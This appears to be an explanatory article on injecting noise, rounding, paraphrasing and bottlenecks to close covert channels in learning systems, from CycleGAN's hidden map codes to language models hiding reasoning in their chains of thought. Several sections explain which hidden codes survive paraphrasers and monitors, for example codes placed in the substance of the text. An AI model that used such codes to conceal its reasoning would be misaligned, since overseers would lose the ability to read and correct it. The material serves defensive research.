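# Injected noise as a way to close hidden information channels in learning systems

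## Hidden information in machine-made outputs and four ways to disturb it

Machine-learning systems often consist of parts that pass information to one another, and some of it can travel in details of the output that people do not notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a case in which one network turned aerial photographs into maps and a second turned the maps back into photographs. A white roof with a pattern of black dots became a solid grey patch on the map, yet the second network put every dot back in its place.

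The map had to contain the information about the dots. When the researchers amplified the contrast in regions that look blank, they found faint, fine-grained variation in the pixel values, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map ruined the rebuilt photograph. A covert channel is a route like this one, through an output that nobody meant to carry the information. The hidden information is called the payload. The sender is the part of the system that writes the payload, and the receiver is the part that uses it. Both may be the same model at different times, as when a language model writes out its reasoning and then uses that text to answer. A defender is anyone who disturbs the output between sender and receiver, hoping to remove the payload but keep the useful content.

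### Why training produces hidden codes

The map-making network, F, learned to hide information without being instructed to, because doing so reduced two training penalties. One came from discriminators, extra networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones, and it rose when F's output did not look like a map. The other, the cyclic consistency loss, measures the distance between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), where G is the network that rebuilds photographs from maps. These penalties conflict because a single map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in roof colour or in where the trees stand. Leaving the dots out of the map makes the reconstruction worse, while drawing them visibly raises the discriminator penalty. F can keep both penalties low by encoding the dots in tiny shifts in pixel values.

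Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to lower the total penalty, does not favour a solution without hidden information over one with it if both have the same penalty. Images also have ample room for hidden information. If each pixel in a 256 by 256 grey image could take either of two neighbouring brightness levels without anyone noticing, the image would offer 65,536 free yes-or-no choices, far more than are needed to encode a few dots. The receiving network also learns alongside the sender. Chu and colleagues found that G became easier to steer with small signals as training went on, so the two networks in effect built the channel together.

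Image translators of this sort are round-trip systems, which are pairs of networks trained so that the second can rebuild the first network's input from the first network's output. Similar pressures exist in three other kinds of system.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The code exists to carry information, so the concern is over-encoding, where it carries more information than its designer intended.

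Agents that invent their own signals start with meaningless symbols and share a reward for solving a task together. Many conventions would work equally well. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that chance factors such as the starting weights determine which one emerges, so an outsider who cannot rerun the training generally cannot predict it.

Language models write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how training could lead a model to hide some of these steps. Training usually rewards correct answers, but it may also penalize some of the steps that lead to them, because they make the text too long or clash with what the user expects. A model could then record a step in its choice between two equally good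 phrasings and read it back later. This is encoded reasoning, where the form of the text, rather than its readable meaning, carries the steps. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, though this might arise as an unintended side effect of training.

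Learned codes differ from ordinary steganography, in which someone deliberately hides the existence of a message. (Cryptography hides only the content.) Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes the Russian spies whom the FBI arrested in 2010, who had hidden messages in the pixels of images on public websites. Spies choose a scheme, agree on how to read it and plan for interference. Nobody plans a learned code in this way. It is invisible because training penalized visible changes, and it resists noise only if training happened to reward that resistance. Mild noise is therefore likely to disrupt a code learned without noise, but less likely to disrupt one learned with it.

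### A leaky program and two prisoners

The problem arose in computer security decades before it arose in machine learning. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and does not want the program's owner to learn it. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can write the data into it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it takes more drastic measures, such as letting the customer determine the bill.

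In Lampson's other, subtler example, the program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and an accomplice program running alongside detects the machine speeding up and slowing down. Other activity makes this signal noisy, but Lampson noted that if the program has any effect on the machine, suitable coding can still get the information through, though perhaps at a very low rate. He proposed slowing the program down or generating spurious disk references as countermeasures. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested bounding the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. The 1973 paper thus contains both a narrow bottleneck and injected noise, along with the main reservation about them, which is that some information can still get through.

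Lampson used "covert channel" only for the machine-load case and called the bill a misused legitimate channel. Schroeder de Witt applies the term to the bill too, and this wider sense covers the map with the invisible dots.

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, introduced the other standard example in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read everything, so they must hide the plan inside text he will approve. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that this story stood in publicly for a classified problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report information such as the number of missiles without secretly revealing their location. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, by Simmons, summarizes the result in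 bits. If a message has *m* bits of open content and *r* further bits that prove it genuine, the prisoners can use *l* of those *r* bits for a hidden message. This leaves only *r* − *l* bits of proof and does not change the open content.

Anderson and Petitcolas call a warden passive if he can only read the messages and raise the alarm, and active if he can also alter them in transit. Wartime postal censors were active wardens who deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

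Reading a learned system's outputs is a weak defence against hidden messages, because the code may follow an arbitrary convention. Odd text may also be innocent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce a strangely worded chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 model and note that nobody can tell whether it is an attempt at encoding or a harmless quirk. Ordinary-looking text is not reassuring either, since Quanta Magazine reports a proof that messages in machine-generated media can be statistically indistinguishable from innocent output. A warden who alters messages does not need to decode them. Anderson and Petitcolas observe that if a sender can add a certain amount of noise to a picture without spoiling it, so can the warden. He can replace all the spare detail with noise if it separates cleanly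 from the content and he understands the medium as well as the prisoners do. If the detail and the content are entangled, he can only reduce the rate at which hidden bits get through.

### Counting hidden information

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A flip of a fair coin yields one bit, and a flip of a two-headed coin yields none because the result is already known. Quanta Magazine's *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) introduces the subject with these two coins. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine an outcome. With *n* equally likely outcomes, it equals log₂ *n*, so a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are more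 likely than others, so a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits per flip.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and reports only "odd" or "even". The report narrows the possible faces from six to three, which reduces the uncertainty from about 2.58 bits to about 1.58, so it carries exactly one bit about the roll.

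Noise makes the amount of information received harder to calculate. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, considers a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and corrupts one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits a second. If the noise is so heavy that the received digits have no connection with the sent ones, about half still match by chance, but they carry no more information than coin flips at the receiving end would. An experiment that reports a receiver recovering 50 percent of hidden digits therefore shows that no information got through, if the digits are binary and balanced.

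A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any use of it can achieve. Shannon proved that it is also the highest rate at which well-chosen codes can make errors arbitrarily rare. Capacity is a property of the whole channel, including the disturbance, and doesn't depend on who is sending.

Such counts need caution because a particular receiver may fail to extract bits that are present. Anwar and colleagues give the example of encryption, which may leave all the information in a text but make it useless to a reader with limited computing power. A failed decoding attempt therefore shows only that one decoder failed, and a stronger one might recover more.

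The other caution, from Schroeder de Witt, is that a small leak can do serious damage when sender and receiver can choose which fact to leak, since a single bit can reveal whether someone has a certain diagnosis. How reassuring a low bit count is therefore depends on what the hidden information is for. Almost any remaining channel can carry one damaging fact, but a long chain of hidden reasoning has to transmit many intermediate results. Roger and Greenblatt rely on this difference when they propose disturbing a long chain of thought at several points, so that too little hidden information survives each stretch to support the next.

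### Four disturbances

Noise injection deliberately adds random variation to a signal. Suppose a sender hides one bit by setting a pixel's brightness to 120 or 121, and a defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels. A receiver that looks at this pixel alone will guess wrong about 43 percent of the time. The visible map stays almost as readable, since roads and buildings cover many pixels and differ by many levels. But if the sender repeats the bit across 100 pixels and the receiver averages them, the error falls to about 5 percent, though the hidden message is then sent at a hundredth of the rate.

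Quantization rounds a signal to a fixed set of levels. If brightness may take only multiples of 8, then 120 and 121 both become 120, so a bit hidden in the difference between them is lost and averaging cannot recover it. Shannon's paper calls this kind of change distortion and keeps the word noise for changes that vary from one transmission to the next. Because the rounding rule is fixed, a sender adapted to the grid can still get its bit through by nudging values across a boundary, since 123 rounds to 120 but 124 rounds to 128.

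Paraphrasing is the counterpart for text. A separate model, the paraphraser, rewrites a passage in different words while keeping its meaning, so its own word choices replace a message hidden in the choice between synonyms. Roger and Greenblatt want the paraphraser to be weaker than the model that wrote the text, so that it can't read the hidden message and carry it over. They also let the defender move second, assuming that developers would train the paraphraser after freezing the writer's weights. This order favours the defender, but it would be reversed if the writer kept learning against a fixed paraphraser.

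A bottleneck limits the total number of bits that can pass, whether through a short internal code, a small set of symbols or a rigid format like Lampson's restricted bill. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, requires fixed templates for sensitive outputs and fills short blocks with random padding. An agent could still signal through which permitted summary it chooses or whether it makes a call, so the stated aim is a low-bandwidth channel that people can monitor, without a guarantee of zero bandwidth. Because a bottleneck limits visible and hidden content together, it may remove useful material before it affects the hidden payload.

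All of these measures have drawbacks. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which surveys altering wardens from network traffic to language models, treats preserving legitimate communication as part of the design problem. It also stresses that comparisons hold only between specific codes and specific disturbances under stated conditions.

All four can be applied after training, during it, or both, and the timing changes what a result means. Disturbing a finished system tests whatever code the sender already uses. If performance drops, the disturbance may have broken a hidden code, or the receiver may just perform badly on inputs unlike those in its training. A disturbance during training changes what the system learns. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains this for paraphrasing. A model that starts to reason in a private language performs worse when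 the paraphraser distorts its meaning, and this pressure should keep the reasoning in language the paraphraser can reword accurately. The same pressure could also teach the model a code that survives paraphrasing. One remedy the roadmap suggests is to train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that such a code would not survive the change.

### Surface form and substance

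Whether a hidden code survives a disturbance depends largely on whether it sits in the output's surface form or its substance. Surface form is how an output expresses something, such as the wording and layout of a text or the faint pixel values of an image. Substance is what the output expresses, such as the claims and examples in a text or the visible objects in a picture. Anderson and Petitcolas give a way to estimate how much hidden information surface form can hold. If two versions of a text have the same meaning, lossy compression could keep one version for both, whereas lossless compression must record which one the author used. The difference between the two compressed sizes is an upper bound on the hidden information that such choices can carry.

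What counts as substance depends on what the output is for. Roof dots are irrelevant to someone using the map to find a street, but the network that rebuilds the photograph needs them. The censor treated "dead" and "deceased" as equivalent in the telegram, but the difference evidently mattered to the recipient.

Noise, rounding and paraphrasing alter the surface form of an output, because that is the part a defender can change easily. A sender can get around them by hiding the message in the content instead. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a message encoded in the places a short story mentions and the order in which they appear. A faithful paraphrase keeps the places and their order, so the message survives, and the defender would have to change the plot to remove it.

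## Theory: how much hidden information can survive noise

The simplest channel to analyse is a picture with random noise on its pixels. A sender adds a small hidden signal to each pixel, and a defender then adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and varies independently from pixel to pixel. Let P be the power of the hidden signal, meaning the average of its squared size, and let N be the power of the noise. Shannon's theory gives the capacity:

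C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per pixel

Suppose the hidden signal moves each pixel up or down by 1/256 of the brightness range, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3/256. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so P/N is 1/9 and the capacity is about 0.076 bits per pixel. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so it can carry about 5,000 bits, roughly a hundred words of plain English.

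Stronger noise reduces the payload, as the table shows for the same hidden signal.

| Noise, in 256ths of the brightness range | Bits per pixel | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 4,981 |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 470 |
| 30 | 0.0008 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 5 |
| 217 | 0.000015 | 1 |

Once the noise is much larger than the signal, capacity is close to 0.72 × P/N. Doubling the size of the noise cuts the payload to a quarter, but no amount of noise cuts it to zero. Reducing the payload to one bit per image takes noise about 217 times the size of the signal, or 85 percent of the brightness range. Noise that large destroys the picture, except perhaps for a faint trace of its largest shapes.

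The 5,000 bits are an upper limit. Reaching it takes very long, carefully designed codes, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained by gradient descent to find one. But even the crude method mentioned earlier, repeating each bit across 100 pixels, lets the image carry 655 bits, and the receiver misreads only about one bit in 2,300.

With ideal coding, the formula also holds when the receiver doesn't know the visible image and so can't subtract it. This covers the second network in a round-trip system, which has no clean copy of the map. The capacity stays the same because the sender knows the clean image and can fit the hidden signal to it, a result by Costa known as "writing on dirty paper". *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth, 2002) extends this result to a very broad class of images. It also shows that Gaussian noise does the most damage among disturbances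 of a given power that don't depend on the image, so a defender gains nothing by changing the shape of the noise.

### Rounding and narrow codes

How well rounding works depends on the picture, and it can let through far less hidden information than noise does when only a few pixel values are legitimate. Cohen and Lapidoth give the example of an image whose pixels are all either +σ or −σ, like a drawing in pure black and white. The defender rounds every pixel to the nearer of these two values. This removes small shifts, so the sender can get information through only by pushing a pixel past the midpoint, which adds a squared error of σ². If the sender's squared error can average at most 1 percent of σ² per pixel, the sender can flip at most 1 percent of the pixels. The capacity is then about 0.08 bits per pixel, whereas Gaussian noise as strong as the hidden signal would leave 0.5. Rounding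 also returns most pixels to their original values, so the user loses very little.

A street map in a few flat colours resembles this drawing much more than a photograph does. Rounding a map's colours to its official palette should therefore remove most faint codes with little loss of useful detail. Photographs have no such palette, and rounding their colours coarsely enough to remove these codes would also remove detail that people want.

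A bottleneck that allows only K different values carries at most log₂ K bits per use, whatever the sender and receiver do. An agent that must choose one of 20 permitted summaries can send about 4.3 bits per message, or slightly more if it may also stay silent. Over a hundred messages, that is more than 430 bits.

How much hidden information a code can carry depends on how many distinguishable values it can take, which may be many more than its size suggests. A layer of eight units stored with 32 bits each can hold 256 bits. Adding noise can reduce this capacity. If the signal in each unit has 15 times the power of the noise, each unit carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits, and the whole layer carries at most 16.

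If the receiver needs 14 of those 16 bits for its proper task, at most 2 remain for anything else. A defender who knows how much information the task requires can leave no room for the payload by setting the bottleneck's capacity to that amount. Nobody knows that amount with any precision for a map or a chain of thought.

### What later steps cannot recover

Once a disturbance has destroyed information about the payload, no later processing can bring it back. Let X be the payload, Y the disturbed output, and Z anything that the receiver computes from Y alone, with or without random choices of its own. Then

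I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so Y and Z together carry I(X;Y) bits about X, and Z alone cannot carry more than the pair.

The inequality holds for every receiver, however capable. If only 50 bits get through a bottleneck, a larger model cannot extract 51. A chain of several steps can carry no more than its lowest-capacity step. Repeated disturbances do not necessarily reduce the total further, because a receiver can decode the payload, correct the errors and encode it again before the next disturbance. With good enough codes, the whole chain then carries as much as its lowest-capacity step. A language model that writes new text between paraphrases could in principle do this.

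In practice, the receiver often doesn't work "from Y alone". A model that reads a paraphrase of its own reasoning usually still has the original question, so it can recompute a lost intermediate result. It may also have access to the undisturbed message, if the software replaces the text but keeps the internal activations that the model computed from the original wording. An experiment on paraphrasing has to discard those activations for its result to be valid.

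### Rewriting a sentence that has four wordings

Suppose a sentence has four equally acceptable wordings with the same meaning. A sender who chooses freely among them can hide log₂ 4 = 2 bits. How much of that survives paraphrasing depends on the rule the paraphraser uses to choose a wording.

| Paraphraser's rule | How often the original wording survives | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Always use one fixed wording | 25% on average | 0 |
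| Pick any of the four at random | 25% | 0 |
| Pick one of the other three at random | Never | 0.42 |
| Keep the original 70% of the time, otherwise pick one of the other three | 70% | 0.64 |
| Swap each wording for a fixed partner, one to one | Never | 2 |

The 0.64 is 2 bits minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty. After seeing the rewritten sentence, the receiver gives a 70 percent chance to the wording it sees and 10 percent to each of the other three. The entropy of those four chances is 1.36 bits. Only about a third of the information survives, even though 70 percent of the wordings are unchanged.

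Two rows in the table are counterintuitive. A paraphraser that always changes the wording leaks 0.42 bits, because the receiver can rule out one of the four possibilities. One that picks at random from all four, and so sometimes keeps the original wording, leaks nothing. The one-to-one swap also changes every sentence, but it leaks more, because a receiver who knows the swap can recover the whole payload. Only nine swaps change all four wordings, so a receiver that trains on the rewritten text could soon learn which one is in use.

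A paraphraser should therefore be judged by whether its wording depends on the original wording once the meaning is fixed, not by how different the two texts look. This makes "put this in different words" the wrong instruction. A better design would extract the claims and have them written up without access to the original phrasing, so that patterns in that phrasing could not be copied. Paraphrasers that work directly from the text tend to preserve some of its form, such as the order of points or the use of a list. If a page offered 100 four-way choices and the paraphraser followed the 70 percent rule for each, 64 bits would get through. Real paraphrasers can do better. The codes that Roger and Greenblatt planted carried at most about 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing.

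Even a perfect rewriter of this kind preserves the substance, so a choice among four equally suitable examples would still carry 2 bits of information.

### A game with two distortion budgets

A defender could try many disturbances besides noise and rewording. To find out what the best one achieves, Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, model the problem as a game. The sender may alter a host picture by at most D₁, and the defender may then alter the result by at most D₂. The sender tries to maximize the information that gets through, and the defender tries to minimize it. The hiding capacity is the amount that gets through when both play as well as they can. This research grew out of copyright protection, where the hidden information is an owner's mark and the party called the defender here is called the "attacker". Moulin and O'Sullivan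 found that many existing hiding systems operate far below capacity, which supports treating capacity figures as upper limits.

Cohen and Lapidoth solved the game exactly for a picture whose pixels are independent Gaussian values, with mean squared error as the measure of alteration. Sender and receiver share a secret key and commit to a scheme. The defender knows the scheme but not the key, and moves second. The best defence is essentially lossy compression. Let A be the power of the picture as the sender leaves it. The defender multiplies every pixel by c = 1 − D₂/A, which lowers the contrast, and then adds Gaussian noise of power c × D₂. When the hidden signal is weak, the capacity comes to about

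½ log₂(1 + c × D₁/D₂)

which is the earlier formula with an extra factor c.

When the allowed changes are small, the extra factor c hardly matters. If a picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, and the sender and defender may change it by 1 and 3 levels respectively, as in the earlier example, c is 0.996. The best defence then leaves about 4,964 bits per image, only 17 fewer than plain noise. If the defender's allowed distortion is half the picture's variance, c falls to one half and about 19 bits survive, compared with 38 under plain noise of the same power.

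Capacity reaches zero only when the defender's budget matches the power of the entire picture, about 51 levels here. The defender can then replace the picture with uniform grey. This changes the picture much less than the 217 levels of noise that still leave one bit, but it makes the picture useless.

These figures do not carry over directly to learned systems. According to Cohen and Lapidoth, independent Gaussian pixels are the easiest cover to hide information in, so a real picture of the same power may hold less hidden information. Squared error is also a crude measure of harm. Recolouring a map changes every pixel but leaves the map useful, while changing a few pixels can turn one house number into another.

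Capacity in this game also depends on both budgets holding for every picture, whereas training penalties are averages. Cohen and Lapidoth proved that no positive rate is achievable if the budgets hold only on average. This result doesn't protect defenders in practice, because most payloads can still get through. For example, a defender with an average budget of 3 levels can blank one picture in about 280 and leave the rest untouched. The sender then can't make errors arbitrarily rare, as the definition of capacity requires, but more than 99 percent of the payloads still arrive intact, which is enough for a learned code to be useful.

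*A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) gives a result that favours the defender more clearly. If no secret key protects the channel, the number of errors needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A picture four times as large would need at most roughly twice as many errors, so spreading a message more widely makes it more fragile. It is unclear whether a learned code counts as unprotected, because its "key" lies in the weights, which the developer owns but cannot easily interpret. A defender who has not located the code presumably cannot aim errors at it and has to use blind noise, in which case a larger picture helps the sender.

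### How far a defender can go before the output is useless

The need to keep a signal useful limits how much noise can be added to it. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines the network security term "minimal requisite fidelity" as a level of signal fidelity that end users still accept but that destroys covert communication. An active warden degrades everything that passes through it to this level. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built software that hides messages in network protocols and a warden that stops them. They distinguish carriers by how well anyone can specify what must be preserved. For unstructured carriers, such as pictures, human perception limits how much the warden can change. For structured carriers, known rules of meaning give high assurance that a warden can eliminate certain channels completely. For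 example, if a protocol requires recipients to ignore a certain field, the warden can fill it with zeros without honest users noticing.

Learned systems fall between these cases. A program could redraw a street map from a list of roads and buildings, which would leave no room for codes hidden in faint pixel changes. A line of arithmetic in a chain of thought also has a standard form. The prose around it does not, and a model that reads its own reasoning may depend on features that a human reader would consider decorative. A copy that is accurate enough for people may therefore not be accurate enough for the receiving network, even when there is no hidden code.

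In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) took the idea of usefulness further and dropped the requirement to stay close to the original. A watermark here is a statistical signal that a generator plants in its outputs so that a detector, which may need a secret key, can recognize them later. They proved that a defender who meets two conditions can remove any such watermark without lowering the quality of the output, even without the key or knowledge of which scheme is in use.

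One condition is a judge that can score how well an output answers the prompt. The other is a way to make small random changes that preserve quality with at least some fixed probability. Repeating these changes must allow the defender to reach every output of sufficient quality in a reasonable number of steps, without getting locked into a cycle.

The defender starts from the watermarked text, makes a small change, keeps it if the judge scores the result at least as high as the original, and repeats. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the starting text. A detector that rarely raises false alarms can flag only a small fraction of good answers, so it almost certainly won't flag the final text.

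The argument applies to hidden messages generally. If the final text is independent of the starting text, it contains no information about the payload, whether the sender hid it in the wording or in the choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues stress that their procedure need not preserve meaning. It only has to turn a watermarked essay into another essay that would get the same grade. Paraphrasing has to keep the substance, so it cannot remove a payload hidden in the choice of examples.

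In their test, a small language model replaced short spans in watermarked news texts written by Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, while reward models and GPT-3.5 judged quality. The strength of each watermark was measured in standard deviations above unmarked text. For the three watermarking schemes tested, the average fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the usual detection threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 then compared the successfully altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

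A score below the detection threshold does not mean the text is statistically independent of the mark. An average score of 1.6 still contains a trace of the mark, and someone who pooled ten such texts marked with the same key would get a combined score of about 5, assuming the scores are independent. The same applies to a hidden payload that a sender repeats over many outputs.

The conditions may also fail for reasoning. A judge of a chain of thought would have to check every step, because a plausible but broken argument is useless to the model that continues from it. Small changes may also not connect all the good answers. Suppose a theorem has two very different proofs, and every series of small edits from one to the other passes through nonsense. The choice between the proofs can hide one bit, which the procedure can never remove. Zhang and colleagues concede that small changes are impossible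 when a prompt has exactly one correct answer, but point out that such an answer has no room for a watermark. Two isolated answers are a harder case for the defender because they do leave room to hide something.

### Bandwidth limits in computer security

Designers of secure operating systems faced the same trade-off and settled for limiting the rate of leakage. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers, described many slow channels as built deeply into system designs and costly to reduce. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, but systems were supposed to be able to log the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every ten seconds.

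In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) considered the justification for these numbers weak. At 0.1 bits per second, a program can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes, and the key may stay in use for eight hours. Gligor suggested 0.002 bits per second for such a system. But for a collection of 10,000 satellite images, even 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable, since an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2 percent of the data.

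A long-run rate can also miss a short message. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its capacity is zero because the rate falls towards zero over time, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks of the clock. The paper proposes supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which states what length of message may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. For a chain of thought, the amount of text could take the place of time. A limit of 10 bits per page would allow 10 bits in a one-page answer, but thousands from a model that reasons over hundreds of pages.

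Noise was a standard tool for meeting such limits, though its drawbacks varied greatly. Many systems numbered new processes in sequence, so one program could signal to another at 10 to 500 bits per second by creating a process or not. Gligor reports that random numbering can make this channel negligible with almost no downside. Nobody needs the numbers to come in a particular order, so randomizing them works for the same reason as choosing randomly among equivalent wordings.

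Clocks were harder, because programs do use the time. Fuzzy time, which Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation first described in 1991, makes every clock available to a program noisy. According to course slides from UC Davis, the clock advances at random intervals and the system rounds the time to the nearest tenth of a second. Fuzzy time slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6 percent, according to Gligor, but its effectiveness is less certain. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system and still predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, fifty times the acceptable level in the guideline. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, examined a hardware channel that can exceed 1,000 bits per second and noted that its capacity under fuzzy time depends on assumptions about the environment. Any bit count for a learned system will also depend on such assumptions.

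When the hidden signal and the useful one share a mechanism, damage to the useful signal rises steeply as noise is added. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which every user with a copy must approve an update, so a high-security program can signal to a low-security one by refusing. Random refusals by others disguise the signal but also block genuine updates. With 13 other users who each refuse 10 percent of the time, the leak in their model is about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1 bit without random refusals, and a genuine update needs nearly five attempts on average. If they refuse 30 percent of the time, the leak falls to about 0.005 bits, but an update needs around 210 attempts. Adding noise to a chain of thought could have a similar effect if the model carries its hidden steps in words that it also needs for its visible ones.

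*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the Pump, a device designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory that avoids much of the performance loss from added noise by adapting the noise to the traffic. A low-security computer sends messages to a high-security one and needs acknowledgements, but the high-security side can encode secrets in their timing. The Pump stores the messages in a buffer and sends its own acknowledgements after random delays. The average delay follows the high-security side's recent response times, so honest users lose almost no performance, while a program that delays its responses to signal slows down its own channel. Kang and Moskowitz put the hidden channel's worst-case capacity at 1/n of that in an ordinary link, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. The bound rests partly on judgement, because they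 did not fully analyse a program that signals through the average delay itself.

They also chose delays with no upper limit, because if random delays never exceeded ten seconds, a program could wait for eleven and the receiver would know that the wait was deliberate. Images have the same problem, since noise of at most 3 brightness levels in either direction cannot disguise a difference of 7 levels between two pixel values. A sender trained with such noise could learn to signal with differences that large, as long as the penalty for visible changes allows them.

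## Tests on finished systems: disturbing the middle of a round trip

A round-trip system makes it fairly easy to look for a covert channel, because its second half, the receiver, rebuilds the original input from the intermediate output. A tester runs an input through the trained system, saves the intermediate output and alters a copy without changing its visible meaning. The receiver then rebuilds the input from both versions. If the alteration ruins the reconstruction, the receiver depended on something besides the visible meaning. The networks don't train during the test, so they can't adapt to the disturbance.

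If disturbing the middle of a round trip ruins the reconstruction, the disturbance may have broken a hidden code, or the receiver may simply cope badly with any unfamiliar input. An intact reconstruction doesn't rule out a hidden code, because the sender may have put the hidden information in something the disturbance preserved. Experiments on two systems, from 2017 and 2026, had opposite results. Faint noise ruined a round trip through maps, while rewording did little harm to a round trip through English text.

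### Noise on the maps

Chu and colleagues trained their image translator, a type called CycleGAN, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. CycleGAN does not need matched pairs that show the same place. Its full cyclic consistency loss also covers the round trip that starts from a map:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

As before, F makes maps, G rebuilds photographs, x is a photograph, and y is a map. The incentive to hide information comes mainly from the first term.

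To test the finished system, the researchers added random noise z to the generated maps and measured

V = E ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V is the average absolute difference between the photographs that G rebuilds from the noisy map and from the clean map. The estimate used 50 photographs and Gaussian noise that varied in strength and in how smoothly it changed across the image.

V came close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, or three levels in an 8-bit image. Nobody looking at the map would notice a change that small, so the noise barely affects how useful the map is to people.

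Smooth noise had a very different effect, with V dropping quickly to its minimum once the researchers set the noise's spatial correlation to 2 (presumably pixels) or more. Smooth noise brightens or darkens a whole patch, which leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels almost unchanged. Most of the hidden information therefore seems to be in those differences, as a faint, fine-grained pattern on top of the visible map. This also fits the damage from JPEG compression, which rounds the finest variations in an image most coarsely.

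These results show that this particular code, learned without noise, was fragile, but they do not measure how many bits the noisy maps could still carry. G is only one decoder, and it never trained on noisy maps, so nothing in its training rewarded averaging over many pixels or correcting errors. In the earlier worked example, noise of exactly this strength left room for about 5,000 bits per image when the hidden signal moved each pixel by one level. The corresponding figure for this system cannot be calculated because Chu and colleagues do not report the strength of the hidden signal in their maps.

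### Why the receiver was so sensitive

V would also be high for a network that overreacted to faint noise, even on a map with no hidden code. Adding the same noise to real maps, which F did not produce, could test this. If G's output changed just as much, brittleness alone could explain the result. Chu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but another of their experiments makes that explanation unlikely.

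They made two copies of a photograph and added a tree to a grassy field in each, at a different place. They ran each copy through F and subtracted the original map from the result, which isolated the faint change each tree caused. When they added both changes to the original map, G rebuilt the photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. G's response was also roughly proportional to the strength of the change. G therefore responded systematically to F's faint patterns, although random noise of similar faintness disrupted its output. Brittleness alone would not explain why G drew both trees in the right places.

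The meaning of a faint pattern depended on the picture around it. When the researchers added the change that encoded the tree to an entirely different image, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced flaws instead. The change also spread far beyond the tree's location in the map, though G could still draw the tree when the researchers masked the distant pixels. A defender would have trouble finding particular patterns to delete, but noise disrupts them without any knowledge of the code.

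Chu and colleagues explain G's sensitivity by comparing it to neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network produce the output an attacker wants. They picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map, then adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to minimize ‖G(y) − x*‖. A faint change to virtually any map was enough to make G produce the target photograph, regardless of the roads and buildings visible in the map.

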